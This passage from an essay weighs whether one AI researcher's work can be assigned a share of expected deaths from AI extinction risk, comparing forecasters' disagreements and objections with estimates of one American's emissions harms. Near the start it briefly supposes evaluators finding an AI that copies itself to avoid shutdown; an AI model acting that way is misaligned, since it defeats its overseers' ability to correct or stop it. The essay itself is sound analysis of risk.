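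Some of that gap comes from the design, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. The forecasts also predate today's systems. But neither side could offer much to settle the disagreement. The groups looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

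The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become, with both putting the chance at about 90% that by 2100 it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. Both observations are fair, and there is no data to show which is the better guide to AI.

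If the catastrophe would kill everyone and there are 10,000 equal contributors, each one's share is 164,000 expected deaths using the concerned group's figure and about 980 using the sceptics'. These results differ by a factor of about 170, while Bressler's two 2025 figures for an American's emissions differ by a factor of three.

### A wide range or no number at all?

One response to this disagreement is to refuse to give a number. The average of the two groups' figures is about 10%, but their geometric mean, which is 13 times the sceptics' figure and a thirteenth of the concerned group's, is 1.5%. Neither method is obviously wrong, so even someone who trusted both groups equally could get answers that differ more than sixfold. The researcher's own contribution is harder still to judge, because no one has evidence precise enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 10.0001% risk. Writing down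 the difference may suggest knowledge that nobody has.

Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that nobody has to perceive the difference one person makes, because it can be calculated by multiplying estimates of the total risk, the value of a delay and that person's share of the work. Someone who rejects one of these inputs can replace it and see how the answer changes.

They can also point out that people regularly put numbers on unprecedented events. A company that has never gone bankrupt still might, and investors' guesses about that chance affect its share price. The comparison is limited, because investors can learn from thousands of other companies that did go bankrupt, and they lose money when they are wrong, whereas nobody could collect a payout for correctly predicting extinction.

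A wide range is better than no number, because some of the inputs are reasonably well known, such as how many people are alive and roughly how many work at the leading companies. The sceptics in the study didn't put the risk at zero, and many found their own forecasts worryingly high. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse over the next 1,000 years, while the concerned group gave 40%.

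However, the range for one researcher should account for more than uncertainty about the probability of extinction. It should run from thousands of expected deaths, to almost none if she is easy to replace, to a negative number if her work makes AI safer. A single figure from the middle of that range would be misleading in a way that Bressler's central estimates are not.

### The objections compared

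| Objection | Against one American's emissions | Against one AI researcher's work | Force against AI, compared with emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is too small to notice | Fails, because the harms are deaths | Fails for the same reason | Equal |
| Nobody can trace a death to one person | Fails, because researchers can estimate totals without tracing | Also fails, though the total is much harder to estimate | Equal |
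| Other people may prevent the harm | Lowers estimates that ignore future rescues | Has little effect if the probability of extinction already allows for this | Weaker |
| Someone else would do it anyway | Lowers the effect somewhat, through prices | Could lower the effect by 90%, 99% or more | Much stronger |
| Most contributions trigger nothing | Matters little, because harm rises fairly smoothly or has many thresholds | Matters a great deal, because there is one threshold and timing may have buffers | Stronger |
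| The chance is too small to count | May exclude one drive, but not a lifetime | May exclude a whole career, but only with a high cutoff that fails for large groups | Stronger |
| The contribution may save lives on balance | Unlikely once hunger, disease and war count | A serious possibility | Stronger |
| The inputs are guesses | True of hunger, disease and war, but much less so of heat | True of the probability, the value of a delay and replaceability | Much stronger |
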